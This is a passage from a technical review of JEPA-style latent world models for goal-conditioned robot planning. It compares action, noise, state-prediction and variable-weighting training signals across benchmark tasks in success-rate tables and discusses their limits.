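LeWM's success rate on Two-Room is 75% in Delta-JEPA's experiments and 87% in the original paper, so comparisons between papers can mislead. Zeng and colleagues tested several methods on the same starts and goals, with six evaluation seeds. In the last row, the only addition to LeWM's training is a network that predicts the true state.

| Model | Two-Room | Cube | Reacher | Push-T |
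|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 83.17% | 69.67% | 82.33% | 84.50% |
| Sensorimotor model | 100.00% | 83.67% | 73.17% | 85.83% |
| Sub-JEPA | 94.17% | 76.83% | 84.83% | 89.50% |
| LeWM with state prediction | 96.33% | 80.67% | 67.17% | 82.83% |

The sensorimotor model gained 17 points on Two-Room and 14 on Cube but lost 9 on Reacher. The drop may be because Reacher's actions are torques. How far the arm moves between two images depends on its speed as well as the torque, and a single image doesn't show speed, so two embeddings determine the action only approximately. A lost feature probably doesn't explain the drop, since Ivashkov and colleagues' nonlinear probe recovered Reacher's joint angles almost perfectly.

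Sub-JEPA averages 86.3% over the four tasks, slightly above the sensorimotor model's 85.7%, although it uses no new information and only loosens the Gaussian penalty. So an action loss has no clear overall advantage on plain backgrounds. The action loss mattered far more in Karmann and colleagues' tests with a changing wooden background.

That robustness has limits, as Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) showed in *CF-JEPA* by adding coloured rectangles at the edges of the image. With two rectangles, the sensorimotor model still succeeded in 86% of Push-T trials but only 10% of Reacher trials, and with more rectangles its success on Push-T fell to 27%. Their model divides the embedding into 128 numbers for what the agent controls and 64 for everything else. Training requires the action to be predictable from the 128 and penalises any trace of it in the 64, and the planner measures distance only over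 the 128. This model reached 48% on Reacher with two rectangles and 57% on Push-T with more. Without rectangles, it reached 61% on Reacher and 78% on Push-T, well below LeWM's published 86% and 96%. Because the distance leaves out the other 64 numbers, a goal can't specify anything the encoder stores only there.

### AVL-JEPA

*AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a penalty on the overall distribution of embeddings can't detect that an encoder has lost the effects of actions. SIGReg and the variance and covariance penalties depend on the embeddings in a batch but not on the actions between them, so shuffling the recorded actions among the transitions would leave these penalties unchanged. A planner, however, relies on how the embedding changes for a given action.

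The prediction loss uses the actions, but it doesn't by itself ensure that the encoder keeps their effects. If the encoder leaves out an effect, the next embedding doesn't contain it either, so failing to predict it doesn't increase the loss.

AVL-JEPA keeps SIGReg and adds an action head. For a change $\Delta z$ from embedding $z$, the head computes

$$r = \phi(z, \Delta z) - \phi(z, 0)$$

and predicts the actions as a linear function of $r$ with no constant term. If the embedding doesn't change, the predicted action is exactly zero, so the head can't guess an action from the state alone. Unlike Delta-JEPA's decoder, it still receives $z$, which helps if the same change calls for different actions in different states.

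After ten epochs, Qiao and colleagues freeze the head and train the rest for two more epochs, adding slight noise to about two thirds of the input images while keeping the prediction targets clean. A model could make noisy and clean images agree by discarding information, so the action loss stays active to discourage this. The table separates the two parts of the method. The test noise is over three times as strong as the training noise and is added to the current image but not the goal image.

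| Test images | Training | Two-Room | Push-T | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | LeWM | 88.4% | 96.0% | 86.4% | 73.2% |
| Clean | Action head only | 92.8% | 95.5% | 82.4% | 69.1% |
| Clean | Noise training only | 85.2% | 91.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Clean | AVL-JEPA | 93.2% | 96.0% | 85.2% | 78.2% |
| Noisy | LeWM | 65.7% | 15.3% | 42.6% | 52.6% |
| Noisy | Action head only | 76.0% | 10.0% | 82.6% | 64.2% |
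| Noisy | Noise training only | 82.6% | 31.3% | 84.0% | 68.0% |
| Noisy | AVL-JEPA | 88.7% | 81.5% | 78.2% | 72.7% |

On clean images, the action head alone helped only on Two-Room. The 4-point drops on Reacher and Cube are no larger than the spread between evaluation seeds, so they may be due to chance. On noisy images, the clearest result is on Push-T, where each part alone performed far worse than the full method.

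Some of the gains carried over to visual changes that were absent from training. With stronger colour saturation, AVL-JEPA succeeded in 62% of Push-T trials, compared with 14% for LeWM, but adding the action head alone lowered success on Two-Room from 55% to 36%. With much brighter images, every version failed in at least 85% of Reacher trials.

These tests measure robustness to changes in appearance more than whether the embeddings lose the effects of actions. A more direct test compared 12 action sequences from each of 100 states in Two-Room. The rank correlation between the distances separating predicted outcomes and those separating real outcomes was 0.35 for LeWM, 0.51 with the action head and 0.53 for AVL-JEPA. The action head therefore makes the embeddings better reflect the effects of actions, at least in Two-Room.

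### Predicting the logged physical state

PhyLatent and the control model for SCALE both used state prediction, in which a small network learns to predict the simulator's true state from the embeddings. If the encoder dropped a feature recorded in that state, this network's error would increase.

*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines the state loss with inverse dynamics and uses no Gaussian penalty. Its network reads two successive embeddings so it can also recover velocity. Adding the state loss to inverse dynamics raised average success over three training runs from 63% to 85% on Reacher, 83% to 98% on Push-T, 94% to 100% on Two-Room and 85% to 87% on Cube. The large gain on Reacher is consistent with the idea that actions alone were a poor signal there.

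On Cube, an average of 17 directions held 95% of the step-to-step change in LeWM's embeddings. The average was 30 with inverse dynamics and 33 with both inverse dynamics and the state loss. So LeWM's spread penalty hadn't stopped the changes within an episode from concentrating in fewer directions.

State prediction doesn't always help. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, it lowered LeWM's success on Reacher by 15 points. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) trained released world models for five more epochs, with or without a state-prediction loss, and found no distinguishable difference between the two. The loss may have had little chance to change the encoder because it was added so late and with a small weight.

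### Inferring which state variables matter

A full simulator state can contain variables that are redundant or irrelevant to the task. *SWIM* (Hu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded actions to weight the variables. A network predicts the action from the standardised state $q_t$ and the change in state over the next one to eight decision steps. A trainable weight $g_k$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the change in each variable $k$ before the network uses it. A penalty on the sum of the weights pushes them down, so a weight stays high only if that variable's change helps to predict the action.

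A network that could guess the action from the current state would have no use for the changes, and all the weights would shrink. Training therefore also requires the true change to explain the action better than changes taken from other examples. The final weights define a distance between states $i$ and $j$,

$$D^2 = \sum_k g_k\,(q_{i,k}-q_{j,k})^2,$$

which replaces the unweighted state distance in SCALE, the method that trains latent distances to follow state distances.

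SWIM's two default versions beat equal weights by 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points, averaged over five manipulation tasks and two planners, and both did better in all five training runs. With the best setting for each task, the largest gain was on Scene, a task with a drawer, a window and buttons. Success there was 39.4% with SWIM, 33.4% with equal weights and 30.5% with LeWM. Choosing the setting by its success rate probably exaggerates that gain.

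To test whether irrelevant variables receive low weights, Hu and colleagues added 26 variables from unrelated Scene recordings to Cube's 22. None of the added variables received a weight above 0.31, and the ranking of the original 22 hardly changed.

The goal may not depend on a variable that helps predict actions. On the original Cube state, the five variables with weights of at least 0.5 were the heights of the gripper and the cube and three measurements of the arm's joints. Success in the task depends only on the cube's position, but the cube's two horizontal coordinates were not among the five. The weights also depend on what the robot did in the recordings. If it never turned the cube on purpose, the cube's angle would tend to get a low weight, even if a later goal specified it.

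### Who has to list the features

The signals differ in what they require during training and in which features they preserve. MotionJEPA's difference images, for example, require no labels.

| Signal | Needed during training | Features it favours | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | Actions | Those that reveal the action | Objects the agent doesn't move, delayed effects |
| Difference images | Images only | Anything that moves between frames | Features that stay still |
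| State prediction | Measured state | Every variable on the list | Anything missing from the list |
| SWIM | Measured state and actions | Listed variables whose changes help to predict actions | Variables that the recorded behaviour leaves alone |

An objection to state prediction is that it gives up the main advantage of goal photographs. Before the goals are known, the designer again has to list the features they may depend on.

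The list of features is needed only in training, when a simulator or a laboratory with extra sensors can supply the measurements. The finished robot needs no extra sensors and still works from its camera and a photograph. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) describes a method of this kind, which trains single embeddings to predict the robot's logged state and pairs of embeddings to predict changes in it, then discards the extra networks. However, a feature missing from the list during training remains unprotected afterwards.

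An experiment with Delta-JEPA on Reacher shows how much the choice of training signal can matter. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced the action with the change in joint positions, the success rate stayed about the same, at 80.5%. With the change in fingertip position, it fell to 64.9%, perhaps because two different arm poses can put the fingertip in the same place. Using both changes gave 76.4%, so adding a signal doesn't always improve success.

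Automatic measurements can reduce the work of specifying goal-relevant features. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) proposes training on the positions or bounding boxes of important objects, which an object detector or tracker can supply. The designer then only has to name the objects, but a box doesn't capture everything about an object. A T-shaped block turned 40 degrees to the left fits an upright box of the same width and height as one turned 40 degrees to the right. An encoder could therefore predict every box perfectly and still give these two goals the same embedding.
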